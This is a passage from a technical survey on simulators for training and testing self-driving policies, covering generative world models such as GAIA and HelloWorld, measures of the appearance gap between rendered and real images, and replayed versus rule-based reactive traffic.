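GAIA-1's decoder predicts a weighted mixture of noise and image, which avoided unnatural colour shifts. To generate video, it starts from pure noise and removes a little in each of 50 steps. A network trained with a squared-error loss to draw the frame in a single step would tend to average the possibilities, so a cyclist who might be in either of two places would appear as a faint smear in both. By taking many small steps, the decoder can draw the cyclist in just one of them.

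The decoder works on seven frames at a time, two of which overlap with the previous batch to keep the video continuous. It then fills in frames between these to reach 25 frames per second. Hu and colleagues got steadier objects and less flicker on the horizon by decoding the end of a video first and working backwards. This works for a demonstration, but a closed-loop simulator can't do it over a whole drive, because the later frames depend on actions that the policy has not yet chosen.

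### GAIA-2: several cameras and more controls

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces token-by-token prediction with latent diffusion, so diffusion now predicts the compressed video itself. The new tokenizer turns each block of eight frames and 32 by 32 pixels into 64 numbers, called latents, rather than one code from a fixed list. A world model with 8.4 billion parameters generates the latents for up to five cameras together.

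Its training method, flow matching, is a close relative of the noise-removal loss above. It blends clean latents with noise, $\mathbf{x}^\tau = \tau\mathbf{x} + (1-\tau)\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, and the network $f_\theta$ learns the direction from noise to data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(\mathbf{x}^\tau, \tau, \text{past}, \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{c}) - (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}) \rVert^2\right]$$

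Suppose one latent has the true value 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.25. The blend is −0.1 and the correct direction is 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining three quarters of the way adds 0.9, which gives the true value, 0.8.

The training set consists of about 25 million two-second clips from the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. Besides speed and curvature, the model accepts 3D boxes that set the positions of other road users, and labels for the weather, time of day, number of lanes and state of the traffic lights. Russell and colleagues propose using the model for training and evaluation. It can recreate one recorded drive in rain, snow or darkness, and generate dangerous situations, such as another car braking suddenly.

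GAIA-2 generated a clip from scratch in 70 per cent of its training examples and filled in a masked area in 10 per cent. Only 20 per cent involved continuing an existing video, which a closed-loop simulator does at every step.

Generating many frames together also makes the simulator less responsive. GAIA-1 can take a new action every 0.16 seconds. GAIA-2 works in a window of about two seconds. When it continues a video, three latent time steps of existing video fill about one second of that window, so it can generate roughly one more second at once. If it generates that whole second together and a child steps into the road at the start of it, the policy can't respond until the next batch, by which time a car at 36 km/h has travelled ten metres.

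Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025. According to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*, it has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and a tokenizer twice as large. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, describes it as a tool for evaluation and validation, whereas Wayve had presented both earlier models as useful for training too. Wayve has not necessarily ruled out using GAIA-3 for training, but testing is a less demanding use.

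### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, started with a general video model rather than driving data. According to Waymo (2026), the Waymo World Model adapts Genie 3, Google DeepMind's interactive world model. Genie 3 responds in real time at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*.

Waymo started there because even a very large fleet rarely encounters a tornado or an elephant, while general video includes plenty of both. It then trained the model further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can control a simulation by specifying driving actions, by changing the layout of the road, signals and other traffic, or by writing an instruction, such as to change the weather. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would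 have recorded.

Waymo suggests using its model, for example, to replay a moment when its car yielded and check whether the car could safely have kept going. The answer depends on how the model makes the other driver react, and Waymo gives no evidence that these reactions are realistic. Its announcement contains only selected examples, with no measurements. The generated lidar scan of an elephant is particularly hard to judge, because presumably no real scan exists to compare it with.

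Waymo acknowledges that longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane, are harder to keep stable. It says a variant of the model handles them with much less computation, but doesn't give figures for either version.

### HelloWorld, an open description

*HelloWorld* (2026) gives far more detail. Its two-billion-parameter model starts from Cosmos-Predict2.5, an existing general video model, and is trained in stages, each needing scarcer data than the last. The model first learns to follow a camera's path in single-camera video, only about a third of which comes from cars. It then learns to keep the views from seven synchronised cameras consistent, and finally to match maps and 3D boxes. A separate branch generates lidar readings from the images.

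| | GAIA-1 | GAIA-2 | HelloWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9.4 billion in three networks | 8.4 billion plus tokenizer | 2 billion |
| Sensors generated | One camera | Up to five cameras | Seven cameras and lidar |
| Length of training clips | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | Mostly about 3 seconds |
| Form of the ego vehicle's movement | Speed and curvature | Speed and curvature | Position and orientation of each camera |
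| Order of generation | One token at a time | A window of frames together | One short chunk of frames after another |

HelloWorld is block-causal, meaning that it generates the frames of each short chunk together, and each chunk can depend on earlier chunks but not on later ones. Many video models generate a whole clip jointly, so the first frame depends partly on the last. This can't work in a closed loop, where the last frame depends on decisions the policy makes after seeing the first. HelloWorld is block-causal from the start of its driving training, so it never learns to rely on future frames.

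HelloWorld's developers connected it to Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving policy, to demonstrate a closed loop. The policy plans a path from the generated images, HelloWorld generates the views along that path, and the cycle repeats. The developers show example drives but no scores, and caution that this isn't a validated simulator. The model doesn't simulate vehicle dynamics or the reactions of other traffic, and part of the network still has access to future maps and boxes.

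### Why generated video drifts

During ordinary training, a world model predicts the next images from recorded history, which is always correct. In a rollout, it has to continue from images it generated itself.

Suppose a model shifts a lane marking two centimetres to the right in each new chunk. Each chunk continues from the previous one, so after 50 chunks the marking is a metre out of place. If the shifts were randomly to the left or right, they would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 14 centimetres. The error added by each chunk can also grow. A slightly blurred road is unlike the sharp roads in the training data, so the model continues from it less accurately, and the next image may be worse still.

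Errors compound in the same way in a policy cloned from human driving. A world model also learns by imitation, but it imitates video instead of steering. In a closed-loop simulator, both kinds of error can build up at once, because the policy's unusual driving requires the model to generate unfamiliar scenes, and the model's faulty images cause more unusual driving.

*HelloWorld* reports larger errors for longer videos. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, its Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) was 7.75 for short videos and 17.81 for long ones. In a separate test on single-camera driving video, the average error in the car's position was 0.68 metres over about three seconds and 5.59 metres over about ten. The position error grew about eightfold while the video became only about three and a half times as long, although the two lengths may not have been tested on the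 same scenes.

### Training on imperfect history

Causal generation limits the model to information available during a rollout. That information can still be wrong, so HelloWorld also trains the model on history that contains errors.

The simpler method is to corrupt the recorded history with noise, altered colours and spatial distortions, and still train the model to predict the correct next chunk. This teaches the model not to copy every fault in its input. But these artificial faults may look quite different from the model's own mistakes, such as a kerb that slowly bends.

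Self-Rollout Alignment trains the model on those mistakes. The model generates a stretch of video, then learns to predict the next chunk of the recording from this generated history. This resembles DAgger, with the recording as the expert.

It is an imperfect expert, though. If the generated video shows a van turning left but the recording has it going straight, the training target requires the van to jump back to its recorded path. The method therefore works best while the generated video stays close to the recording. Maps, boxes and the ego path help keep it close.

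To speed the model up, the developers train a "student" version that needs four denoising steps instead of 20. The student first learns from recorded history. It then generates videos from its own history, and the original model, called the teacher, provides a training signal that makes them more like the teacher's output, without requiring them to match a particular recording. The table gives results for ten-second videos that start from a real image.

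| Version | Error in camera angle | Error in position | Mismatch between cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 20 steps | 2.03° | 4.90 m | 4.18 pixels |
| Student, trained on recorded history | 2.57° | 2.86 m | 5.20 pixels |
| Student, after training on its own history | 1.66° | 1.89 m | 3.51 pixels |
| Real video | – | – | 1.73 pixels |

Surprisingly, the finished student beats its teacher on every measure with a fifth of the steps. Training on its own history could plausibly explain this, but that stage also introduced a different loss, and *HelloWorld* has no experiment that separates the two. It also doesn't compare models with and without Self-Rollout Alignment. The main support for these methods is therefore the argument that a model should train in the conditions it will face.

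### Objects that vanish or change

A world model retains a limited stretch of video, about four seconds for GAIA-1. If a lorry hides a cyclist for five seconds, the model's input no longer shows the cyclist, and the model may generate an empty road behind the lorry. HelloWorld's memory is limited too, and its developers note that it cannot keep a street the same when the car returns to it. After a drive round the block, a junction might have different shops or a different number of lanes.

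3D boxes help with this because a separate program can track the cyclist and keep supplying a box. But GAIA-2's boxes carry no identity, so the model has to infer whether boxes in successive frames belong to the same vehicle. A red hatchback could enter a blind spot and come out silver, which hardly matters for steering. It would matter more if a van came out as a cyclist, but each box also gives a category and dimensions, which should make that less likely.

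An object can also look inconsistent from one camera to another. The test used for HelloWorld matches points in neighbouring images and checks whether the matches fit the cameras' known positions. HelloWorld's best version has an error of 3.51 pixels, twice that of real video. The test misses some depth errors, so it could pass a car that appears at the wrong distance.

Visual quality scores don't reliably detect any of this. When the developers removed the real starting image, the teacher's average visual score rose from 0.775 to 0.790, but the mismatch between cameras grew from 4.18 to 4.89 pixels. HY-WorldPlay, a general world model in the same study, had excellent consistency scores partly because little in its videos moved. It also followed the requested camera path much less accurately than HelloWorld.

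### When the video does not follow the action

If a policy commands a gentle left turn and the video shows a sharp one, the policy learns the wrong relation between steering and its result. In HelloWorld's test for this problem, a second network estimates the camera's path from the generated video, and that estimate is compared with the commanded path. The position errors in the table above come from this test and may be partly due to the estimating network.

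An error of 1.89 metres can still affect what the policy learns. Suppose the simulator rewards the policy for stopping five metres before the line at a crossing, and measures that distance from its vehicle model. If the video shows the car three metres from the line when the vehicle model puts it at five, the policy would learn to stop when the line looks three metres away. On a real road, it would then stop two metres too close.

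Recorded driving contains few of the actions that a policy tries while learning. In HelloWorld's raw data, 83 per cent of clips carry the label "straight road", and only about 0.5 per cent of the short training windows include acceleration or braking of 3 m/s² or more, a threshold well below the braking in an emergency stop. The developers keep all of these windows and drop some of the uneventful ones, but they can't add manoeuvres that nobody recorded.

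A subtler fault arises because human drivers choose their actions in response to what they see. Russell and colleagues gave GAIA-2 only the speed of a car setting off from rest, and it generated a scene with a traffic light turning green. This is a reasonable prediction, because drivers usually set off when the light changes, but in a simulator it reverses cause and effect. If a policy drives off at a red light, the simulated light might turn green, which would teach the policy that red lights don't matter. The demonstration doesn't prove that this would happen, because no red light was already in view, but the same correlation is present in any recording of law-abiding drivers. Supplying the state of the light as a separate input should help.

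A model that follows a commanded path exactly can also be misleading. HelloWorld generated the views along a path that went through a road barrier into the oncoming lane. The paper presents this as evidence of flexible control, which it is, but a real car would have hit the barrier. In example videos from GAIA-1 and GAIA-2, the ego vehicle swerves towards oncoming traffic and the other car moves out of the way. Real drivers sometimes manage this, but it also fits optimistic bias, the tendency of a world model to show a safe outcome where the real one would be a crash.

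### The cost of a simulated second

GAIA-1 did not run in real time. For each second of video, it had to generate 3,600 tokens one after another before the decoder started its 50 steps. GAIA-2 generates its latents in parallel, but Russell and colleagues still list real-time speed as future work.

*HelloWorld* gives the clearest figures: on eight GPUs, the teacher took 358 seconds to generate 6.1 seconds of video from seven cameras, and the student took 78. The student needs about 13 seconds for each simulated second. Its denoising is ten times faster than the teacher's, but compressing and decompressing the video takes as long as before and now accounts for much of the total.

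The HelloWorld student generates about 0.6 million pixels per second per chip, compared with 121.5 million for the Gaussian-splatting renderer SplatAD and 9.7 million for NeuRAD. These ratios are approximate because the hardware differs. The early CARLA policy trained for 10 million steps. The HelloWorld student would need nearly five months on eight chips to generate the images for that many steps, with seven cameras and ten steps per second. SplatAD would need about six days on one chip for images of the same size. Most groups could not generate enough images this way for a policy that needs hundreds of millions of steps, so training in a generative model favours short rollouts and policies that have already learned to drive by imitation.

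### What each kind of simulator guarantees

A reconstruction keeps the geometry fixed. A van parked at the kerb stays in the same place however often the policy brakes, reverses or repeats the drive. Its position may be off by a few centimetres, but the error is the same every time, so an engineer can find and correct it. The weakness is coverage, since the images get worse away from the recorded route until there is nothing useful to render.

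A generator isn't limited to routes close to the recorded one. Waymo says that Gaussian splatting breaks down when the simulated route differs too much from the recording, while its own model stays realistic and consistent. The model's output may well look more realistic, but on a route nobody drove, there is no recording to show whether a lane or a parked van is in the right place, and a second run with a different random draw may put it somewhere else. Engineers can see from the visible damage in a bad reconstruction that they shouldn't trust it, but a generated image can be clean and sharp even when the street it shows doesn't exist.

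This is acceptable for some purposes. A policy learning to cope with snow can train on any believable snowy street. But the street has to stay the same throughout the rollout, and the car has to move through it as commanded. There is no agreed standard for how well a model must do this before anyone relies on it for safety, and Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds that no existing benchmark is adequate for making that judgement.

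## Do the simulated images look real to the driving software?

The appearance gap depends on how the driving software responds to simulated images, but researchers usually judge those images by how much they look like real photographs.

### What the image scores measure

Most papers on neural rendering and generated video report some of the same five scores.

| Score | What it compares | Better when |
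|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | A rendered image and the real photograph, pixel by pixel | Higher |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas of the two images | Higher |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | The features that a trained image network extracts from the two images | Lower |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | The statistics of a set of simulated images and a set of real ones | Lower |
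| FVD (Fréchet video distance) | The same for video clips, including their motion | Lower |

For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. A PSNR of 26, typical of a good street reconstruction, corresponds to an error of about 5 per cent of full brightness. Small objects hardly affect this average. In a 1,920 by 1,080 image with a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 50 metres ahead covers about 950 of the two million pixels. If the renderer left out the pedestrian and those pixels were wrong by 30 per cent of full brightness, PSNR would fall from 26.0 to 25.9.

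For FID and FVD, a network built for another purpose first turns each image or clip into a list of numbers. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses 2,048 numbers per frame from a photo classifier for FID, and 400 per clip from a video classifier for FVD. The score then compares the mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ of these lists for the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$, as *ReactDrive* (2026) sets out:

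$$d = \lVert\boldsymbol\mu_r-\boldsymbol\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\boldsymbol\Sigma_r+\boldsymbol\Sigma_g-2(\boldsymbol\Sigma_r\boldsymbol\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A generator could put every car in the wrong place and still match these statistics. In *Drive&Gen*, a Waymo study, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came close to showing this by withholding the 3D boxes that tell their video model where to put other road users. The cars moved to different places, but FVD improved slightly, from 39.9 to 39.0. The average error of a planner (a policy that outputs a path) over five seconds rose from 0.86 to 1.12 metres. When they asked for night-time video instead, FVD jumped to 493, while the planner's error barely changed, at 0.88 metres. They attributed the jump to the small number of night drives in the real set, since the night videos looked about as realistic as the others.

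FID and FVD also don't necessarily match human preferences on driving video, according to *MAD* (2026). *OneFixer* (2026) warns that small test sets and short clips inflate FVD, so values from different papers are rarely comparable.

### Running the same software twice

A better test is to render a recorded moment from the same position, run the unchanged driving software on both the real and rendered images, and compare the outputs.

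The software's responses to real and simulated data have to be compared in pairs because overall statistics can match by accident. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) gives the example of software that brakes hard equally often in simulation and on the road. In simulation it might be reacting to pedestrians who aren't there, and on the road to shreds of tyre. Accuracy scores have the same problem. A detector that finds 80 of 100 cars in the real images and 80 in the simulated ones has the same accuracy on both, but if it misses a different 20 in each set, its results differ for 40 cars.

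In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested UniSim with BEVFormer, a network that detects objects in camera images and places them on an overhead map of the road. They used 79 PandaSet drives for training and 24 for testing. They measured detection by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | mAP, recorded path | mAP, simulated path shifted 2 m |
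|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | Real images | 40.9 | – |
| Real images | UniSim images | 40.2 | 37.0 |
| UniSim images | Real images | 39.9 | 37.1 |

On the recorded path, UniSim's images were almost as good as real ones for both testing and training a detector. When the viewpoint moved two metres to the side, the detector's score fell by nearly four points.

The older methods in the same study show the risk of relying on PSNR. Instant-NGP, a general neural renderer, had a PSNR of 24.0, better than the 21.1 of FVS, which warps and blends recorded photographs. But the detector trained on real images scored 22.6 on Instant-NGP's images and 36.9 on those from FVS. FVS was also better on LPIPS and FID, in line with the detector's results.

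Yang and colleagues then rendered each training drive along the recorded path and along paths 0.5 and 2 metres to the side, keeping the content of the scenes the same. A detector trained only on these images scored 41.4 on real photographs, slightly more than one trained on real photographs. Training on real and simulated images together gave 42.9. Simulated images from the recorded path alone gave 39.9, so the gain presumably comes from the extra viewpoints.

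They also ran a complete driving system, which detects objects, predicts where they will go and plans a path. Detections on real and simulated images had an agreement score of 0.82 out of 1, and predictions had an average error of 1.68 metres. The planned paths had a "consistency" error of 6.09 at five seconds, against 6.15 for FVS and 13.44 for Instant-NGP. The results table gives no unit, but if this is a distance in metres, the plans differed by more than a car's length even though the detector's accuracy had hardly changed. Most of that difference may be in how far along the road the car gets, which is less serious than a difference in lane, but the average doesn't separate the two.

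### Detectors that lose half their accuracy

A year later, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) got much less favourable results from a larger test in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* They rendered 111 nuScenes drives with NeuRAD, which several of them had helped build, and kept the test images out of its training. They ran three object detectors (FCOS3D, PETR and BEVFormer) and MapTRv2, which maps lane lines, kerbs and crossings.

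The researchers measured how well detections from real and rendered images agreed, as well as how accurate they were. To measure agreement, they scored the detections from rendered images as if those from real images were the correct answers, did the reverse, and averaged the two scores. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning, a short extra round of training in which rendered images replaced some of the real ones.

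| Software | mAP before: real / rendered | mAP after: real / rendered | Agreement before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 / 13.5 | 31.2 / 23.5 | 46.3 / 58.7 |
| PETR | 38.6 / 20.2 | 35.1 / 29.3 | 55.4 / 70.7 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 / 29.1 | 38.5 / 31.7 | 76.6 / 78.9 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 / 54.0 | 64.9 / 56.0 | 71.8 / 74.5 |

On the same rendered images, FCOS3D lost 58 per cent of its accuracy and BEVFormer lost 24 per cent, so the appearance gap depends on the software as well as the images. It also depends on the recordings. BEVFormer lost under 2 per cent with UniSim on PandaSet, which is easier to reconstruct than nuScenes because its cameras and lidar have higher resolution. Developers therefore have to measure the gap with their own software and data.

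Fine-tuning recovered about half of the lost performance for FCOS3D and PETR, and between 20 and 30 per cent for the other two. But it also lowered PETR's score on real photographs by 3.5 points, which outweighs the gain for software that has to drive a real car.

Rendering enough images for fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, so Lindström and colleagues also trained a network to add NeuRAD's typical faults to ordinary photographs. Training on these altered photographs raised BEVFormer's score on rendered images to 33.0, higher than fine-tuning on renderings did, but lowered its score on real images to 37.5. Adding ordinary noise and blur instead helped BEVFormer somewhat on rendered images but had no effect on FCOS3D.

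For BEVFormer, all the image scores they tried (PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID) predicted agreement to some extent, LPIPS and FID most strongly. This seems to conflict with the Waymo result, but NeuRAD leaves cars where the recording had them, so a bad score mostly means a blurred or distorted image. A generative model can draw a sharp car in the wrong place, and FID is not designed to detect that.

### Newer renderers and generated video

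Both studies used renderers that later systems have surpassed in image quality. On held-out PandaSet frames, *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* reports a PSNR of 23.5 for a reimplementation of UniSim, 26.1 for NeuRAD, 26.8 for SplatAD and 27.0 for its own Gaussian system, XSIM. XSIM leads SplatAD by more on the Waymo Open Dataset, with 29.8 against 27.1. Lindström's correlations suggest that such gains should narrow the gap for detectors, but this is a guess because the XSIM study didn't test driving software.

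*DecoupleGS* tests UniAD, a published driving policy, on real images and then on renderings of the same scenes from four simulators. It measures the average error of the planned path and the shortest time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit something if nobody changed speed or direction.

| Input to UniAD | Average path error | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
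| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

Three of the four simulators increased the path error by between 24 and 51 per cent, so Gaussian splatting and other recent methods haven't eliminated the appearance gap. The best result came from the simulator built by the group that ran the test, and I would want another group to repeat it before relying on the ranking. The paths within a scene can also differ by more than the average errors do. If UniAD's path is 0.76 metres too far left with the real images and 0.82 metres too far right with the renderings, the errors differ by only 0.06 metres but the paths are 1.58 metres apart.

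Wang and colleagues designed a test that avoids this problem. Their planner has some randomness, so it can produce several plans for one scene. For each scene they sampled ten plans $\tau_i$ from the real video and ten plans $\tau_j$ from a generated video with the same road layout and traffic, then measured the distance between the two sets:

$$T=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\min_j\lVert\tau_i-\tau_j\rVert+\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\min_i\lVert\tau_i-\tau_j\rVert$$

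The test matches each plan with its nearest neighbour in the other set. It then mixes the 20 plans, splits them at random into two new groups and recomputes the distance $T$, repeating this a thousand times. A scene fails if fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a larger $T$ than the original split.

If the planner treated real and generated video identically, about 95 per cent of scenes would pass. Only 69.6 per cent did, and 55.3 per cent without the boxes. Wang and colleagues call the planner's response "broadly similar", which seems generous when about 30 per cent of scenes failed rather than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Even a pass doesn't prove that the plans match, because ten samples can miss a small difference. The videos were only 128 pixels square, far less detailed than the images in the other studies, so the result is weak evidence of how a current high-resolution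 model would do.

Generated video was still useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained the planner further on a million generated clips and then on real ones, and compared it with a planner given the same number of extra training steps on real video alone. The planner trained on both had a slightly lower average error on real drives, at 0.733 metres compared with 0.747 overall, and 0.710 compared with 0.733 at night.

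### Away from the recorded path

Shifted views usually have no real photograph to compare with, and *ReactDrive*, for example, computes both FID and FVD along recorded paths only.

Lindström and colleagues moved the simulated car sideways and tested two detectors fine-tuned to cope with rendering faults. They took each detector's detections from the real, unshifted images, adjusted them for the new position and compared them with its detections from the shifted renderings. BEVFormer's agreement fell from 77.4 on the recorded path to 68.3 at one metre and 59.5 at two metres. FCOS3D's fell from 61.6 to 39.7. The mapping network's score dropped from 59.2 to 39.6 mAP at two metres. In one scene, the shifted car should have been straddling the edge of the road, but the network drew the edge beside the car, as in normal driving.

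The network might have made that mistake even with a perfect photograph, because cars in the training data rarely straddle the edge of the road. Lindström and colleagues tested this idea by turning the car instead of shifting it. At 30 degrees, the mapping network scored 19.3. After fine-tuning on rendered images that included turned views, it scored 43.3. In a version of the test with separate training and test locations, fine-tuning also raised its score on real images, from 26.6 to 27.5. Much of the original drop therefore probably came from unfamiliar viewpoints, but the experiment can't isolate their effect, because the network might also have learned to handle the particular faults of turned renderings.

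Real photographs from the new position would settle the question. *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (2024) provides some by combining several drives through the same places, with 90,810 frames in 104 cases. *Para-Lane* (2025) uses repeated drives in parallel lanes, and *MV2* (Dharavath, Mukkamala and colleagues, 2026) uses several vehicles. These collections are meant for scoring images, but anyone could also run a detector or a policy on the matching pairs of real and rendered images. That would be the most useful next step for this kind of test.

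Simulated video also has to look right when the car changes speed, not just position. *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (2026) tested Epona, a published world model, on a plan to drive at half the recorded speed. The estimated camera path was close to the planned length, at 1.18 times, but the distance to the scene ahead changed only about a quarter as much as in real video, as if the street were moving along with the car. Each frame might look fine to a detector, but a policy trained on such video could learn that slowing down does little to keep its distance from a parked car.

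### Waabi's 99.7 per cent

In March 2025, Waabi announced that its simulator, Waabi World, was 99.7 per cent realistic. The claim concerns the path of a truck, and the images are only one of the things that affect it. Waabi recreates a recorded situation in simulation, lets the same version of its driving software drive in closed loop, and compares the simulated truck's path with the real one's. Urtasun gives the formula as

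$$\text{realism score}=(1-\text{average relative distance})\times 100$$

This is a harder test than comparing detections frame by frame, because errors in the images, the other traffic, the software's reaction time and the truck's physics can all build up over the drive.

The five examples in the announcement are all highway manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for a vehicle on the hard shoulder or taking an exit, with scores from 99.0 to 99.8. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi compares snippets of about 20 seconds and has run many thousands of them. The announcement doesn't give the number of snippets, list the situations or name anyone outside Waabi who checked the result. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Waabi's competitor Wayve, told TTNews that the match was strong but that "without technical details, its significance is unclear".

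It isn't clear what the distance is relative to. Urtasun told TTNews that when a truck advances 30 metres, Waabi can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres, which suggests dividing by the distance travelled. Suppose the score averages this ratio over every moment of a 20-second snippet. A real truck travelling at 30 metres per second changes lanes after ten seconds, and the simulated truck stays in its lane. The two are then about 3.7 metres apart for the rest of the snippet, but the truck has already covered at least 300 metres, so the score is still about 99.6. A score of 99.7 therefore wouldn't rule out this mistake in some of the snippets, though nothing suggests that Waabi's simulator makes it.

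### The frames that decide safety

Most frames of a drive are easy to handle. If 20 frames out of 10,000 show a child stepping out from behind a van, a simulator could mislead the software in all 20 and still match reality in 99.8 per cent of frames. The main results above are averages over whole sets of drives, and none of the studies gives separate results for the frames in which a different output would have caused a crash.

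Lindström and colleagues left out night drives and heavy rain, which are among the hardest conditions, because no neural renderer for driving could handle lens flare and spray at the time. They report higher agreement for nearby objects than for distant ones, which is reassuring because nearby objects are usually more urgent. But they also show a poor rendering in which BEVFormer misses cars close to the ego vehicle.

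Few dangerous moments have been recorded, so it is hard to test the software on real and simulated versions of the same one. Yang and colleagues showed UniSim's driving system avoiding a car that cuts in and another that approaches in its lane, but these scenes were invented, so there was no real drive to compare them with. Staging near-misses with dummies on a test track and then reconstructing them would supply some of the missing pairs. With existing recordings, developers could look at where the software responds differently to the real and simulated versions, starting with the cases that have the shortest time to collision.

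### Agreement does not mean the artefacts are harmless

Even perfect agreement in these tests wouldn't prove that the simulated images are suitable for training. The tested software has usually learned from real photographs, which don't contain rendering artefacts, so it has had no chance to learn to use them. If it gives the same output on the real and simulated versions of a scene, the artefacts don't disturb it, but they could still contain information that a policy trained in the simulator would learn to use.

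Suppose a simulator inserts a car to stage each dangerous cut-in, and the inserted cars have slightly sharper edges than the rest of the traffic. A detector trained on real images finds them as easily as any other car, so the images pass a test based on detection. But a policy trained in the simulator could learn to brake for sharp edges, which would not help it when a real car cuts in.

Training on simulated images and testing on real ones is a better check, and UniSim's detector did well on it. But that detector learned from labelled boxes to find every car, whether or not the car was about to do something dangerous. A reinforcement learning policy is rewarded for the outcome of the drive, so it benefits from learning any visual cue that predicts the outcome, including one that exists only in the simulator.

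## Do other road users respond realistically to the simulated car?

Even if every simulated frame looked as good as a photograph, the simulator would still have to determine where the other cars are. If the policy brakes where the recorded driver kept going, the recording doesn't show what the driver behind would have done.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 36 km/h with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed, and the policy brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car stops about five metres behind the first. In a simulator, the outcome depends on how the simulator moves the second car.

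### Log replay

In log replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle after about 2.75 seconds. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the widely used nuPlan simulator, says that replay recreates the recorded data almost perfectly but warns that the simulation "quickly diverges" when the policy acts differently from the recorded driver. RAD nevertheless used log replay for reinforcement learning.

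Replay can also make traffic too cooperative. If the human driver merged and the car behind slowed to make room, that car slows at the same moment in every rollout, even if the simulated car shows no sign of merging. A policy trained on such scenes could overestimate how often gaps will open.

Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, state the assumption behind log replay explicitly. They split the state of a scene into $L^{ego}$, the position, heading and speed of the ego vehicle, and $L^{world}$, which covers everything else. They then assume that the rest of the world depends only on its own past:

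$$L^{world}_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}^{world}(L^{world}_t)$$

The right-hand side includes neither the ego vehicle's state nor its action, so the recording already contains every future state of the world. Only the ego vehicle therefore needs a model.

This makes it possible to calculate the best action by working backwards from the end of a recording. Let $\hat V_t$ be the highest return the car can still collect from time $t$, and $\hat Q_t$ the return if it first takes action $a$:

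$$\hat V_t(L^{ego})=\max_a \hat Q_t(L^{ego},a),\qquad \hat Q_t(L^{ego},a)=r_t(L^{ego},a)+\gamma\,\hat V_{t+1}\bigl(\mathcal{T}^{ego}(L^{ego},a)\bigr)$$

The reward $r_t$ uses the recorded positions of the other road users at time $t$. Chen and colleagues divide the ego vehicle's possible states into 96 by 96 positions, four speeds and five headings, which gives 184,320 table entries per time step, and compare 28 actions. The results serve as training targets for a policy that receives only camera images and its own speed, and that can learn to recover from mistakes not in the recordings. If one other car could react, a table covering both cars at the same resolution would need about 34 billion entries per time step.

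Chen and colleagues assume that other road users do not react to the car. They acknowledge that this assumption "clearly does not hold", but their policy drove well in CARLA, where the other cars do react. It scored 31.4 on CARLA's public leaderboard, compared with 25.0 for the previous best entry, which had used 40 times as much data. On a separate test in an unfamiliar town, it completed 94 per cent of routes on empty roads and 74 per cent in dense traffic.

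Some of their design choices probably made the assumption less harmful. The value maps they show cover only the next 1.25 seconds, which leaves other drivers little time to react. The reward encourages braking near other road users and has no separate collision penalty, so the policy isn't punished when a replayed car hits it from behind. CARLA's traffic is also much simpler than real traffic. The result shows that replay can teach useful driving over short horizons, but it is little evidence that replay can teach a policy to negotiate a merge with a person.

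### Traffic that follows rules

nuPlan also offers reactive traffic based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In its standard form, the model sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the desired speed, $s_0$ the minimum gap, $T$ the desired time gap, and $a$ and $b$ the normal acceleration and braking rates. In the braking example, suppose the ego vehicle has slowed to 6 m/s and the car behind is 13 m away, travelling at 10 m/s. With $v_0=15$ m/s, $s_0=2$ m, $T=1.5$ s, $a=1$ m/s² and $b=2$ m/s², the following car brakes at about 5 m/s².

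This prevents the false crash, but the modeled driver reacts instantly, never looks away and always knows the exact gap. A policy could learn that it is safe to brake sharply or force its way into a lane because the car behind will always respond.

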